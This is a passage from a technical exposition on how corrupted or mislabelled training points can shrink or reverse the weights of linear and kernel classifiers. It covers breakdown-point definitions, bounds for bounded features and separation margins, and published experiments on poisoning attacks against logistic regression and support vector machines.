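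The proof compares any candidate fit with the rule that has all coefficients at zero, whose logistic loss is ln 2 per point. Because the clean classes overlap, every direction of the coefficient vector misclassifies at least one clean point by at least some fixed distance. If the vector is long enough, its loss on that one point exceeds the zero rule's loss on the whole data set. In the 100-point example with one added point, the zero rule's total loss is 101 ln 2, or about 70. A positive weight w has a loss of more than 20w on the 20 points it misclassifies, and a negative one has a loss of more than 80|w| on the other 80. The refitted weight must therefore lie between −0.88 and 3.5, even if the added point is a million units away.

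Zhao and colleagues extend the observation to other losses. With a ridge penalty, the weights are finite for any training data, as the bound √(ℓ(0)/λ) already implied. Without a penalty, they are finite as long as no linear rule separates the training set, and a data set with outliers is rarely separable. The usual definition of breakdown has a related problem in nonlinear regression. Stromberg and Ruppert (1992) rejected it in *Breakdown in Nonlinear Regression* because whether an estimator breaks down can depend on which parameters are used to write the same curve.

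### Slopes that shrink to zero

Added points can also drive the slopes of a logistic fit to zero. Croux and colleagues call this implosion, and they call it explosion when the slopes go to infinity. They define the breakdown point as the smallest fraction of added points that can cause either. When the slopes are zero, the features no longer affect the prediction and the intercept equals the log-odds of the labels. Every object then gets the same probability, and the rule puts them all in the larger class.

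Their second theorem shows that adding 2(p − 1) well-placed points can make the slopes arbitrarily small, where p is the number of coefficients including the intercept, so there are p − 1 features. The breakdown point is therefore at most 2(p − 1)/(n + 2(p − 1)), which tends to zero as the sample size n grows.

The construction puts two points with opposite labels at the same distant spot on each feature axis. We consider a rule whose slope vector has length at least δ, where δ is fixed.

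1. If its boundary stays away from one of these distant spots, the rule is confidently wrong about one of the two points there.
2. If its boundary passes near all of them, it lies far from the clean data. The rule then gives every clean point the same label with great confidence, and it is badly wrong about the clean points of the other class.
3. Moving the spots outward raises both costs until either one exceeds the total cost of the zero rule. The best fit must therefore have slopes shorter than δ.

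When an estimate explodes, its standard errors explode too, which can alert the analyst. Croux and colleagues note that the standard errors do not explode under implosion, which makes it harder to detect.

They illustrate implosion with a 39-observation version of the breathing data that Joossens later used. The clean fit has slopes of 5.22 and 4.63. They added one observation at (s, s), labelled as a case in which the blood vessels narrowed, and varied s. For large positive s, the clean rule already classifies the point correctly, and the fit barely changed. As s went towards minus infinity, both slopes went towards zero, and the share of correct classifications fell close to 50%. The theorem uses four points for two features, but here one was enough. A likely reason is that the outlier moves along a diagonal within four degrees of the direction of the clean slopes, so it pulls against nearly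 the whole slope vector.

Implosion is more relevant than explosion, but it still concerns the length of the weight vector. The point at −30 in the 100-point example cuts the logistic weight to a sixteenth of its size without changing any decision. Croux and colleagues simulated 1,000 samples of 100 observations with two features and true slopes of 0.141, then added 11 bad leverage points to each. The average slopes fell by more than 80%, to about 0.024, but the share of original observations classified correctly fell much less, from 63.8% to 59.4%.

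### The angular breakdown point

Zhao and colleagues drop length and look at direction. Let w₀ be a reference weight vector. The angular breakdown point is the smallest fraction m/n such that replacing m of the n training points can produce a weight vector w with

w·w₀ ≤ 0.

If the inner product of w and w₀ is negative, w has turned more than 90 degrees from w₀. A zero product also counts as breakdown, and it occurs when w is at exactly 90 degrees to w₀ or is the zero vector. The reference w₀ can be either the weights that minimise the expected loss on uncontaminated data (the population version) or, since those are unknown in practice, the weights fitted to the clean sample (the sample version).

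For the two Gaussian classes considered earlier, whose features have equal spread in all directions, a rule at 90 degrees has an error rate of 50%.

If a linear classifier's loss is continuous, decreases as the margin grows, and has no upper limit for badly misclassified points, then its angular breakdown point is 1/n, so one corrupted point is enough to cause breakdown however large the training set. This theorem covers hinge, logistic and exponential loss. Squared loss is not decreasing, but Zhao and colleagues prove the same result for it separately. The theorem does not require convexity, and it holds with or without a ridge penalty.

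The proof treats an extreme point as a constraint. Suppose one corrupted point moves out to infinity in a fixed direction, and let u be the direction of its signed point. Any weight vector with w·u < 0 misclassifies the point by a growing margin, so the loss on that point grows without limit. This does not happen when w·u ≥ 0. In the limit, training minimises the loss on the clean points subject to w·u ≥ 0. The attacker does the most damage by choosing u = −w₀/‖w₀‖, which turns the constraint into w·w₀ ≤ 0.

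Several extreme points impose several such constraints, but one is enough. The clean points still determine which of the permitted vectors training selects.

### How far out the point must be

The limiting argument does not show how extreme the corrupted point has to be. For convex losses without an intercept, a short calculation does. Let S be the sum of all signed points, S = Σ yᵢxᵢ. At w = 0 every margin is zero, so the training objective equals ℓ(0) and its gradient is ℓ′(0)S/n. The ridge penalty contributes nothing to the gradient there. A convex function never drops below its tangent, so the objective at the trained weights w is at least

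ℓ(0) + ℓ′(0) (w·S)/n.

The trained weights minimise the objective, so its value there is at most ℓ(0). Hence ℓ′(0)(w·S) ≤ 0. All four convex losses have a negative slope at margin zero, and therefore

w·S ≥ 0.

The trained weights never have a negative inner product with S, the sum of the signed points. An attacker who adds one signed point equal to −S − t·w₀, where w₀ is the original weight vector and t is any small positive number, changes the sum to −t·w₀. The new weights w then satisfy w·w₀ ≤ 0, which is angular breakdown. The added point must have length about ‖S‖, which is n times the length of the average signed point and so grows with the sample size n.

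In the 100-point example, S = 80 − 20 = 60. With one feature the condition is exact, so the weight changes sign when the added point passes −60, for every convex loss and every ridge penalty. The table gives the weights refitted without a penalty.

| Added signed point | Logistic | Hinge | Exponential | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.386 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.600 |
| −30 | 0.086 | 1 | 0.022 | 0.030 |
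| −59 | 0.0006 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| −61 | −0.0005 | −0.016 | −0.0003 | −0.0003 |
| −100 | −0.0084 | −0.010 | −0.0050 | −0.0040 |

The weight passes continuously through zero under the three smooth losses but jumps under hinge loss. Hinge loss has the same angular breakdown point as the other three, even though its influence function is zero on these data.

With more features, the condition on S is sufficient for breakdown but not necessary, so a smaller point may also cause breakdown under a particular loss.

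An intercept changes the quantity that the attacker has to reverse. Compare the trained rule with the best rule that has w = 0 and only an intercept. Under that rule all positive points have the same margin, and so do all negative points. The best intercept balances the total pull of the two classes, which makes the gradient with respect to w a negative multiple of the difference between the class means, m₊ − m₋. The same tangent argument then gives

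w·(m₊ − m₋) ≥ 0.

One point far enough out can drag its class mean past the other one and reverse this difference.

### What the simulations show

Zhao and colleagues give a toy example that fits this calculation well. Each class has 100 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution with unit variances, centred at (1, 0) for the positive class and (−1, 0) for the negative. The best possible rule uses only the first feature and has an error rate of 15.9%. They replaced one positive point with an outlier centred at (−90, 0), (−180, 0) or (−240, 0), then trained AdaBoost and logistic regression without a penalty, and a support vector machine with λ = 1/200.

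The difference between the class means on the first feature is 1.99 minus a hundredth of the outlier's distance, so it should change sign when the outlier is at about −199. With the outlier at −240, all three weight vectors made an angle of more than 90 degrees with (1, 0). The error rates were 45% for AdaBoost and logistic regression and 44.5% for the support vector machine, and the weights stayed bounded throughout.

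These error rates are near 50%, whereas the reversed rule in the 100-point example gets 80% of the clean points wrong. With one feature, the weight can only flip to the opposite sign. When there are two features, a tiny negative weight on the first is enough to fit the outlier, and the direction of the boundary depends on chance patterns in the second, which is unrelated to the class. The boundary is then almost perpendicular to the best one, so the rule amounts to guessing.

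Their larger simulation has ten features, of which only the first two separate the classes. The class centres are at ±(1, 1, 0, …, 0), so the best possible error is 7.9%. Each class had 50 points for training, 50 for choosing the penalty, and 2,500 for testing. They replaced one positive training point with an outlier centred at −r times the positive class centre, varied r from 0 to 250 in steps of 25, and repeated each setting 100 times. They measured the angle between the fitted direction and the best possible one.

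Without an outlier, all methods came close to the best possible error and none broke down. As r grew, error rates and the share of runs with angular breakdown rose quickly for the three unbounded losses. Exponential loss did worst, followed by logistic loss and then hinge loss. At r = 250 all three were close to random guessing and broke down in most runs, while a bounded sigmoid loss never did. The lengths of the weight vectors stayed bounded for every method, so none would have counted as broken down under the textbook criterion. The pattern was the same with 100 features and 80 training points per class.

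For an average sample of this kind, the difference between the class means reverses near r = 99 for any convex loss. The order among the losses therefore probably reflects how much each one shrinks the weight before r reaches 99, as the table above suggests. With the added point at −30, exponential loss keeps 3% of its clean weight, logistic loss 6% and hinge loss all of it. This shrinkage is harmless with one feature, but with ten it makes the weights on the uninformative features relatively large. If sampling noise leaves a weight of 0.1 on such a feature, the boundary tilts by 4 degrees when the useful weight is 1.386 and by 49 degrees when it is 0.086.

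Zhao and colleagues also extend the definition to kernel classifiers by measuring the angle between the transformed weight vectors. An attacker then has less freedom, because transformed inputs do not point in every direction. If the transformed space has d dimensions and the kernel is unbounded, d corrupted points are enough to cause breakdown, so the angular breakdown point is at most d/n. The attacker picks d distant inputs whose transformed vectors span the space, writes the reference vector as a weighted sum of them, and gives each input the label opposite to the sign of its coefficient. For a quadratic kernel on two features, d = 6.

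In a simulation with that kernel, the two classes had the same centre, but one spread six times as widely as the other. A single outlier raised both the error rate and the share of breakdowns under the unbounded losses. Of the three methods, AdaBoost again did worst and the support vector machine did best. But the outliers were extreme, and their average distance ranged from 100 to 100,000 times that of the wider class.

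### When 90 degrees does not mean 50% error

Weights at 90 degrees to the best ones do no better than guessing when the features have equal spread in all directions, but this can fail when the spread is unequal. Suppose two Gaussian classes are centred at ±(2, 1), with independent features whose standard deviations are 1 and 0.5. The best weights are (2, 4), with an error rate of 0.23%. The weights (2, −1) are at 90 degrees to these, so the fit counts as broken down, yet its error rate is 7.3%, well below the 50% of guessing. The opposite weights, (−2, 1), are also at 90 degrees and have an error rate of 92.7%.

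Much of this comes from the choice of units. If we record the second feature in units half as large, its standard deviation becomes 1, the best weights become (2, 2) and the rule (2, −1) becomes (2, −0.5). The rule's predictions are identical, but the angle is now 59 degrees. Whether a particular corrupted fit counts as a breakdown can therefore depend on the units. The 1/n theorem still holds, since one point can force w·w₀ ≤ 0 in any units. When comparing individual fits, it is safer to standardise the features first or to report the error rate as well.

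The definition also leaves out the intercept. As an outlier moves farther out and the logistic slope passes through zero, the intercept approaches the log-odds of the training labels. If 60% of the labels are positive, that is ln 1.5 = 0.405, so at a slope of 0.05 the threshold is about −8.1. If the clean features all lie between −4 and 4, the rule then labels every object positive and errs on 40% of them, even though its weight still has the correct sign. When the classes are unequal, the rule can therefore become useless before the angle reaches 90 degrees.

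A rule can also degrade badly without breaking down. For example, a tilt of 60 degrees nearly doubled the error rate for the evenly spread classes with ‖μ‖ = 1, but it does not count as breakdown.

### Does breakdown need a symmetry?

In *Breakdown and Groups*, Davies and Gather (2005) doubt that new definitions of breakdown mean much outside a few classical problems. The 50% ceiling for location estimators comes from requiring the estimate to shift by the same amount as the data. They show that a similar ceiling exists whenever the problem has symmetries that can move the estimate arbitrarily far. They know of no case without such symmetries in which the best reasonable estimator has a breakdown point below 100%.

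In their logistic regression example, swapping the two labels reverses the sign of every coefficient, and rescaling or shifting the features changes the coefficients to match. An estimate that always sets every coefficient to zero respects these symmetries, because none of them changes it. It also never goes to infinity, so its breakdown point is 100%, even though it is worthless as a classifier.

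For readers who object to a constant estimator, they also offer one that uses the data. It minimises the squared difference between label and fitted probability plus a small penalty on the squared scores. With k features and clean points in general position, it stays bounded as long as k + 1 of the original points remain, so its breakdown point for n points is 1 − k/n. For two features and 100 points, that is 98%.

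The journal printed several replies. Hampel answered that equivariance, the requirement that the estimate follow the symmetries of the data, was never part of the original definition, and that the breakdown point should be adapted to the problem. Xuming He asked readers to follow the spirit of the definition rather than the letter. He suggested that a classification tree could reasonably be said to break down when it does no better than random guessing. He also agreed with Davies and Gather that, in logistic regression, zero is not a special value for an estimator, though it often is for a test.

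Genton and Lucas proposed that an estimator breaks down when it no longer conveys information about the clean data. Their main example is a time series in which one huge outlier drives the estimated dependence between successive values to zero. Zhao and colleagues considered an earlier version of this definition and found that it does not work for classifiers either. The clean points still affect the weights after an extreme outlier constrains them, so the estimator has not broken down by this definition, even though its error rate is near 50%.

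Oja observed that, in models with a linear predictor, multiplying the features of half the data by a large constant c gives an estimate 1/c times the one obtained by dividing the other half's features by c. The estimate must therefore be able to grow without limit or shrink to zero when half the data change. The breakdown point is thus at most one half, but again only for the length of the coefficient vector.

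Tyler came closest to the angular definition, thirteen years before Zhao and colleagues published it. Tyler was studying principal components, the directions in which data vary most, and suggested that the leading component breaks down when contamination makes it perpendicular to the leading component of the clean data.

In their *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, Davies and Gather (2005) objected that when data vary almost equally in two directions, an imperceptible change can swap the leading direction for its perpendicular, and that "breakdown" is the wrong word for this. They conceded that they could not exclude a sensible definition based on the relation between two estimates.

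The same objection applies to classifiers. If the 100-point example had 51 points at +1 and 49 at −1, the signed points would sum to 2, and one added point just beyond −2 would reverse the rule. Little would be lost, because the clean data hardly favoured one direction. The sample version of the angular breakdown point takes the clean fit as its reference, however weak the evidence for it, so it can count such trivial reversals as breakdown.

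A year later Davies and Gather (2006), in *Addendum to the Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups"*, showed that the breakdown point of a direction estimator also has an upper bound. They count the estimator as broken down when contamination makes the direction undefined. Under this definition, a symmetry that, applied twice, gives back the original is enough to ensure that the breakdown point cannot exceed one half.

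Swapping the labels is such a symmetry for classifiers, so the angular breakdown point also cannot exceed 50% for any training method that treats the two labels alike. With 100 training points, flipping the labels of the first 50 gives one corrupted set, and flipping the labels of the other 50 gives another. Each set is the other with all labels swapped, so the method must return w for one and −w for the other. At least one of these makes an angle of 90 degrees or more with the reference.

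The constant estimators that concerned Davies and Gather are not a problem here. An estimate of zero has no direction, so it counts as broken down even before any data are corrupted. A fixed nonzero weight vector violates the symmetry because it does not reverse when the labels do.

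## Do bounded features and well-separated classes protect the classifier?

One added point reverses a classifier only if it is extreme enough, which in the 100-point example means beyond −60. Many real features cannot take such values. A pixel's brightness stays between 0 and 1, and a patient's age rarely passes 110. With limits like these, an attacker needs many bad points. The number depends on the limits, the distance between the classes, and how many clean points constrain each weight.

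### How many bounded points reverse the sum

The count follows from the earlier result that, for convex losses without an intercept, the trained weights never have a negative inner product with the sum S of the signed points. Suppose the n clean signed points average to a vector of length μ, so that S has length nμ, and suppose no signed point can be longer than R. Then k added points change the sum by at most kR, and they do so when they all lie at distance R in the direction opposite to S. The sum reaches zero when kR = nμ. At that moment the bad share of the data is

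k/(n + k) = (μ/R)/(1 + μ/R) = μ/(μ + R).

With slightly more than this, the attacker can make the new sum point directly away from the clean weights, which is enough for angular breakdown. In the 100-point example, μ = 0.6.

| Longest permitted signed point R | Added points needed | Share of all points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 30 | 23.1% |
| 5 | 12 | 10.7% |
| 10 | 6 | 5.7% |
| 60 | 1 | 1.0% |

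At these counts the sum is exactly zero. Logistic, exponential and squared loss then give a weight of zero, which counts as breakdown. Hinge loss is a borderline case. With 12 added points at −5, the total loss is 112 for every weight between −0.2 and 1, so training could still return the clean weight of 1. A thirteenth point changes the weight to −0.2.

An attacker who replaces points instead of adding them needs slightly fewer. Swapping a +1 for a −5 lowers the sum by 6, so 10 swaps out of 100 are enough. Including an intercept need not change the number of added points required. If two classes of equal size have centres equally far from the origin on opposite sides, the attacker can split the added points evenly between the two labels, and the difference between the class means reverses at the same k.

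With one feature, μ/(μ + R) is the exact breakdown share when corrupted points are added, because the weight always has the same sign as the sum. With several features, it is only an upper bound on the angular breakdown point, because there may be a way to reverse the weights that takes far fewer added points than reversing the whole sum.

### Clipping and standardising

Clipping replaces any feature value beyond ±c with the nearer limit, so with d features no signed point is longer than R = c√d. In the ten-feature simulation by Zhao and colleagues, each class centre lies μ = 1.41 from the origin. Clipping every feature at 3 gives R = 9.5 and raises the share of the data an attacker must corrupt to about 13%. With 100 features, of which the same two are useful, R is 30 and the share falls to 4.5%, because the other 98 features allow longer corrupted points without moving the classes apart.

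One can also limit R directly by shrinking every feature vector that exceeds a chosen length. But a clean vector with 100 features of unit variance has a length of about 10, so a limit much below 10 would alter most of the clean data.

Choosing a clipping limit requires knowing the normal scale of each feature. The usual method is to standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Standardising alone gives no protection, because it rescales good and bad values alike, and an unpenalised classifier with an intercept makes the same predictions afterwards. It helps only as preparation for clipping, and the ordinary mean and standard deviation are unsuitable for that because they are not robust to corrupted values.

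If one wrong value of 1,000 is added to 100 values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the mean becomes 9.9 and the standard deviation 99. Clipping at three standard deviations from the mean then leaves any value up to 307 unchanged. With 12 wrong values of 1,000, clipping changes nothing, because each lies only 2.9 standard deviations from the mean. If a share p of the values all equal the same outlier, they lie at most √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations from the mean, however extreme the outlier is. This limit is less than 3 when p is above 10%.

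The median and the median absolute deviation do much better. If the 100 clean values are normal, and we multiply the median absolute deviation by the usual 1.48 to put it on the scale of a standard deviation, the same rule clips the 12 wrong values to about 3.6.

Using the smallest and largest values to scale each feature from 0 to 1 is even more fragile. A single value of 1,000 squeezes all the ordinary values into a narrow range at one end. Experiments often avoid these problems by computing the scale from clean data. Zhao and colleagues standardise a set of breast-cancer measurements with the ordinary mean and standard deviation, which is harmless there because they corrupt only the labels.

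### What a bounded kernel guarantees

The count above gives an upper bound on the breakdown point, but a user wants a lower bound. Zhao and colleagues give one for kernel classifiers. For unbounded kernels, they also give an upper bound of d/n, where d is the dimension of the transformed space, which goes to zero as the sample grows. They extend this upper bound to infinite-dimensional spaces, provided that a limited number of arbitrarily long transformed vectors can always be combined to give the clean rule.

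If the kernel is bounded, the breakdown point is bounded away from zero. As before, let κ be the maximum length of a transformed vector. With a ridge penalty λ and no intercept, no margin falls below −B, where B = κ√(ℓ(0)/λ), so no point's loss exceeds ℓ(−B). Let δ be the clean-data objective of the best rule at least 90 degrees from the reference, minus that of the best rule overall.

1. Replacing m of the n points raises the objective of the clean rule by at most m·ℓ(−B)/n.
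2. The same replacement lowers the objective of any rule on the wrong side by at most m·ℓ(−B)/n.
3. Breakdown therefore requires 2m·ℓ(−B)/n ≥ δ, so the corrupted fraction must be at least δ/(2ℓ(−B)).

The published theorem has a 4 in place of the 2. It also covers a bounded intercept, whose bound adds to B.

The guarantee is small in practice. A classifier with zero weights has loss ℓ(0) and counts as broken down, so δ is at most ℓ(0). With a Gaussian kernel and λ = 0.01, the theorem can guarantee at most 2.3% for hinge loss, 2.1% for logistic loss, 0.2% for squared loss and 0.001% for exponential loss. These ceilings fall as λ shrinks, reaching 0.25% for hinge loss at λ = 0.0001, so lowering the penalty as the data set grows loses the protection.

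The same theorem applies to a linear classifier with clipped features, with κ = R. In the 100-point example with hinge loss, λ = 0.01 and R = 5, the objective is 0.41 for the clean rule and 1 for zero weights, so δ is 0.59. With ℓ(−B) = 51, the theorem guarantees a breakdown point of 0.3%, which is about 35 times lower than the true value of 10%.

### Rare groups and the separation margin

Real classifiers lie somewhere between such guarantees and the count μ/(μ + R), and they need not be near the upper end even when a perfect rule can separate the classes. Suppose the features are scaled so that every point has length at most 1, and some perfect rule through the origin lies at least a distance γ, the separation margin, from every clean point.

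Suppose a clean training set has 1,000 points with two features. The signed point (the features multiplied by the ±1 label) is (0, 1) for 900 of them and (0.1005, 0) for the other 100. A rule with weights (9.95, 1) classifies every point correctly with a margin of 0.1, and minimizing hinge loss with a negligible penalty gives this rule. If bad points are added with signed point (−1, 0), each pulls the first weight down with a force of 1, while the 100 rare points pull it up with a total force of 100 × 0.1005 = 10.05. With ten bad points, the weights stay at (9.95, 1). With eleven, they jump to (−1, 1), which is 129 degrees away, and the rule misclassifies all 100 rare points.

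Here μ is 0.9 and R is 1, so reversing the sum would take about 900 added points, but eleven were enough to turn the classifier by more than 90 degrees. The 900 common points make up nearly all of the sum, but they are zero on the first feature, so they don't constrain its weight. Again, the classifier does much better than guessing despite the turn, with an error rate of only 10%, but it fails completely on the rare group.

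Long and Servedio (2011), in *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise*, use a construction of this kind to prove a general limit. For any target error rate ε and separation margin γ up to 1/8, there is a clean distribution with margin γ on which minimising a convex loss almost certainly misses the target under malicious noise at a rate of 16εγ. The probability of success is at most e^(−c/γ) for some constant c, whatever the sample size. For ε = 5% and γ = 0.1, the noise rate is 8%.

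The proof gives the rare group a share of 2ε, so misclassifying all of it produces twice the permitted error. If the bad points outweigh the rare group in the slope of the objective where the first weight is zero, convexity forces the best first weight to be negative. The factor 16 allows for sampling variation and for a second kind of bad point, which ensures that the loss has a minimum. The theorem assumes a differentiable loss that never increases with the margin, and it allows the common penalties. Hinge and squared loss don't meet these assumptions, but the slope argument needs only a negative slope at margin zero, which both have.

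The rate εγ is also roughly what convex training can achieve. Talwar (2020), in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*, credits Ben-David and colleagues with showing in 2012 that hinge loss tolerates corruption of order εγ. Long and Servedio describe a non-convex method that tolerates more, by a factor of order √log(1/γ), which is about 2.6 for γ = 0.001. Its output is a vote among many random linear rules rather than a single linear classifier.

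Talwar gives a density condition under which clean data do better than this worst case. Each clean point and direction define a thin slab of space around the point, perpendicular to the direction. The condition is that, for every direction and nearly every clean point, this slab holds at least a fraction ρ of the clean data. The linear classifier that minimizes hinge loss, with its weight length capped at 1/γ, then classifies nearly all clean points correctly as long as the signed points in every subset of the bad data sum to a vector shorter than ργ/2 times the number of clean points.

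The argument is by contradiction. If the trained rule misclassified a clean point, all its neighbours in the slab would also have low margins. Each would then pull at full strength and contribute more than γ/2 in a common direction. The bad points would have to balance this total, but their sum is too short to do so.

With unit-length features, this allows up to ργ/2 bad points per clean point. If ρ is a sizeable constant, the tolerance is of order γ and no longer depends on the target error. In the example with 1,000 points, the slab around a rare point can contain only the rare group, so ρ is 0.1 and the theorem guarantees safety only for fewer than 5 bad points. In fact, the rule still worked with 10 bad points and failed with 11.

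### Separation, spread and range

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, noticed that the best known attacks on linear classifiers did great damage on some standard data sets and almost none on others, even without any defence. They first solved a one-dimensional case exactly. Two equally common Gaussian classes have means m₋ ≤ m₊, a distance D apart, and the same standard deviation σ. The features must stay between −u and u, and the attacker may add q points per clean point. Training minimises hinge loss over the threshold, with the weight restricted to +1 or −1. The clean error is then Φ(−D/2σ), and the worst error an attacker can cause is

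- Φ(D/2σ) if the attacker can flip the weight;
- ½Φ((−D + 2s)/2σ) + ½Φ((−D − 2s)/2σ) otherwise, where s is the furthest the attacker can push the threshold.

For classes centred at ±m, flipping the weight raises the hinge loss on the clean data. It can lower the loss on each added point by at most 1 + u, the hinge loss of the worst permitted point under the correct rule. The weight flips once q(1 + u) reaches the increase in clean loss. The table gives the results for σ = 1 and 3 added points per 100 clean ones.

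| Class centres | Clean error | Worst error if the weight keeps its sign | Feature limit u at which the weight flips | Error after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 30.85% | 30.92% | 27 | 69.1% |
| ±2 | 2.28% | 2.36% | 96 | 97.7% |

Below the flipping limit, making 3% of the points bad has almost no effect on the classifier for either pair of classes. Features can be much larger for the better-separated pair before the weight flips sign, though a flip does more harm for that pair. However, fixing the weight at ±1 rules out the gradual shrinkage seen in ordinary training, and Suya and colleagues leave the general case open.

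For any number of features they prove an upper bound. Let L be the average clean loss of the clean classifier, and let Size be the range of its scores w·x over all permitted points. For a loss that is at least 1 on every mistake, the error after an attack is at most

L + q·ℓ(−Size).

The trained rule minimises the total loss, so its total is no higher than the clean rule's on the same data. If the clean rule's boundary runs through the permitted region, each added point has a loss of at most ℓ(−Size) under that rule.

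The bound is loose. In the 100-point example with features between −5 and 5 and hinge loss, L is 0.4 and Size is 10, so with 3 added points the bound is 73%, while the actual error stays at 20%. The bound still shows what to measure along the clean weight vector: the separation between the classes, their spread, and the range open to the attacker.

Suya and colleagues then trained linear support vector machines and logistic regression on seven data sets, with 3 added points per 100 clean ones. They tried four published attacks on each and kept the largest error. In the table, separation is the distance between the two classes' average scores, spread is the standard deviation of the scores within a class, and range is Size.

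| Data set | Clean error, SVM | Rise, SVM | Separation / spread | Separation / range | Rise, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 (handwritten digits) | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 | 1.8 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 | 2.3 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 | 2.5 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 | 5.8 |
| Dogfish (photos of dogs and fish) | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 | 6.8 |
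| Enron (spam and ordinary email) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 | 33.1 |
| Enron without near-boundary points | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 | 33.0 |

Rises are in percentage points, and the two ratios are for the support vector machine. The ratios correspond well to the damage. On Enron, the permitted points span a range about a hundred times the distance between the classes, and the error reaches nearly 35% with 3% added points. On the digits 1 and 7, the error rises by less than the share of added points.

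Separation over range is closely related to μ/R. The two ratios would be equal if the classes differed only along the weight vector and the permitted range were centred between them. Reversing the difference between the classes would then take about 1 added point per 100 clean ones on Enron, 5 on Dogfish and 23 on MNIST 1–7. With 3 added points per 100 clean ones, only Enron is past its limit, and it was the only dataset of the three where the classifier collapsed.

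Clean accuracy is a poor guide to how vulnerable a classifier is to corrupted training data. Removing the 3% of emails closest to the clean boundary (last row) cuts the clean error to 0.2% but leaves the vulnerability unchanged. Adult has the highest clean error in the table and is among the hardest datasets to damage. Suya and colleagues had to compute Adult's ratios on only the correctly classified points, because ratios computed on all points track its final error rather than the increase caused by corruption.

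Neither ratio orders the data sets perfectly. Dogfish has a larger separation relative to its spread than MNIST 4–9 but is still more vulnerable, which only the range explains. Adult has the highest values of both ratios for the support vector machine, yet its error rises slightly more than that of the two most resistant digit pairs. Suya and colleagues describe the relation as a correlation, but when they changed one factor at a time on MNIST 1–7, vulnerability changed gradually with it, which is some evidence of causation. Each figure is the best result of four attacks, so it is a lower bound on the possible damage, and a small rise may partly reflect weak attacks.

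### Filtering and better features

If range matters, removing outlying points before training should help. Suya and colleagues tested this on Enron with two filters together. One drops points far from the centre of their class, and the other drops points that lie too far along the line between the two centres. The filters raised separation over range from 0.01 to 0.11, while separation over spread stayed at 1.18. They cut the error after the attack from 34.8% to 28.8% and raised the clean error from 2.9% to 3.2%.

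So an elevenfold increase in the ratio reduced the damage by only a fifth. Filtering limits how far out an attacker can place poisoned points, but it does not separate classes that overlap heavily relative to their spread, and the Enron classes still overlapped this way after filtering.

Better features address both. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships in small photographs, using features from neural networks. They limited each feature of the added points to its range in the clean data. With deeper networks and longer training, both ratios rose and the damage shrank, with a correlation of −0.98 between the damage and each ratio. This result depends on the networks having been trained on clean data.

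### Logistic regression on features between 0 and 1

Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, measured how much damage poisoning can still do when every feature is bounded. They scaled all features of eight data sets to between 0 and 1 and kept the added points within the same range. They then trained logistic regression with a ridge penalty on 30% of each data set. The table gives the loss of test accuracy in percentage points, averaged over five random splits.

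| Data set | 5 added per 100 | 10 added per 100 | 20 added per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase (spam filtering) | 26.0 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| College (type of university) | 14.4 | 18.0 | 18.5 |
| Banknote (counterfeits) | 13.2 | 17.6 | 28.7 |
| OJ (choice of juice brand) | 3.5 | 6.4 | 9.3 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 2.7 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| fgl (forensic glass) | 1.5 | 12.7 | 17.1 |
| Biopsy (breast cancer) | 1.4 | 3.5 | 9.9 |
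| Smarket (stock index direction) | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

The spam data, Spambase, again does badly. It loses the most accuracy at 5 and 10 added points per 100, and only Banknote loses more at 20. This is probably because the box is large compared with the region the clean emails occupy. Most emails lack most of the counted words, so their scaled features lie near 0, whereas an added point can take values up to 1 on all 57 features at once. Smarket appears unaffected only because its clean classifier is right just 51.2% of the time, which leaves almost no accuracy to lose.

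Accuracy understates some of these losses. Costa and colleagues also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions unrelated to the true labels. It falls close to zero on Spambase when 10 or more points are added per 100, and on College when 15 or more are added. A classifier that puts nearly every object in one class also scores close to zero, even when that class is large enough to keep accuracy fairly high.

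The experiment calls for caution about the earlier results. Suya and colleagues found ratios that track vulnerability, but Costa and colleagues did not measure such ratios, and they decline to draw a general rule from their eight data sets. They suggest several possible causes of their results, including the size of the clean scores, the curvature of the objective and the freedom the box allows. They also note that the penalty confounds the comparison, because they add it to the summed loss with λ fixed at 1. This makes the penalty per training point much weaker on a large data set like Spambase than on a small one like fgl.

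Costa and colleagues tried to establish how much the best possible attack could raise the loss on the clean training data, using software that searches for a provable maximum. They ran 128 searches of up to an hour each, and none finished with a proof. The best upper limits on the loss were 4% to 72% higher than the loss caused by the strongest attacks found, depending on the data set and the number of added points. The measured drops therefore come from attacks that exist, but stronger attacks may exist too.

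Even a proven maximum would apply to the loss, not the errors. On Spambase, the attacked classifier's loss on the clean training data rose from about 908 to 998 as the added points increased from 5 to 20 per 100, while the drop in test accuracy barely changed.

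## Can wrong labels alone break a classifier trained with a convex loss?

An attacker who can change only labels can do much less damage per point than one who can place points anywhere. In the 100-point example, the signed points originally sum to 60, and flipping the label of a majority point lowers that sum by 2. Flipping 30 of the 80 majority labels leaves 50 points on each side, which makes the weight zero under logistic, exponential and squared loss. One more flip reverses the weight under all three, and under hinge loss too. Replacing a single point with one at −1,000 did the same damage.

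Random label errors do even less damage here. If every label flips independently with probability ρ, the expected counts are 80 − 60ρ and 20 + 60ρ, so the sum averages 60(1 − 2ρ), which is positive for every ρ below one half. The logistic weight falls from 1.386 to 1.05 at a flip rate of 10% and to 0.24 at 40%. At flip rates below one half, the weight's sign can reverse only by chance. This happens about 9% of the time with 100 points and a 40% flip rate, and becomes rare with more data.

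With one feature, then, random flips shrink the weight and leave the decisions alone. With two features they can do far worse.

### A four-point data set that random flips break

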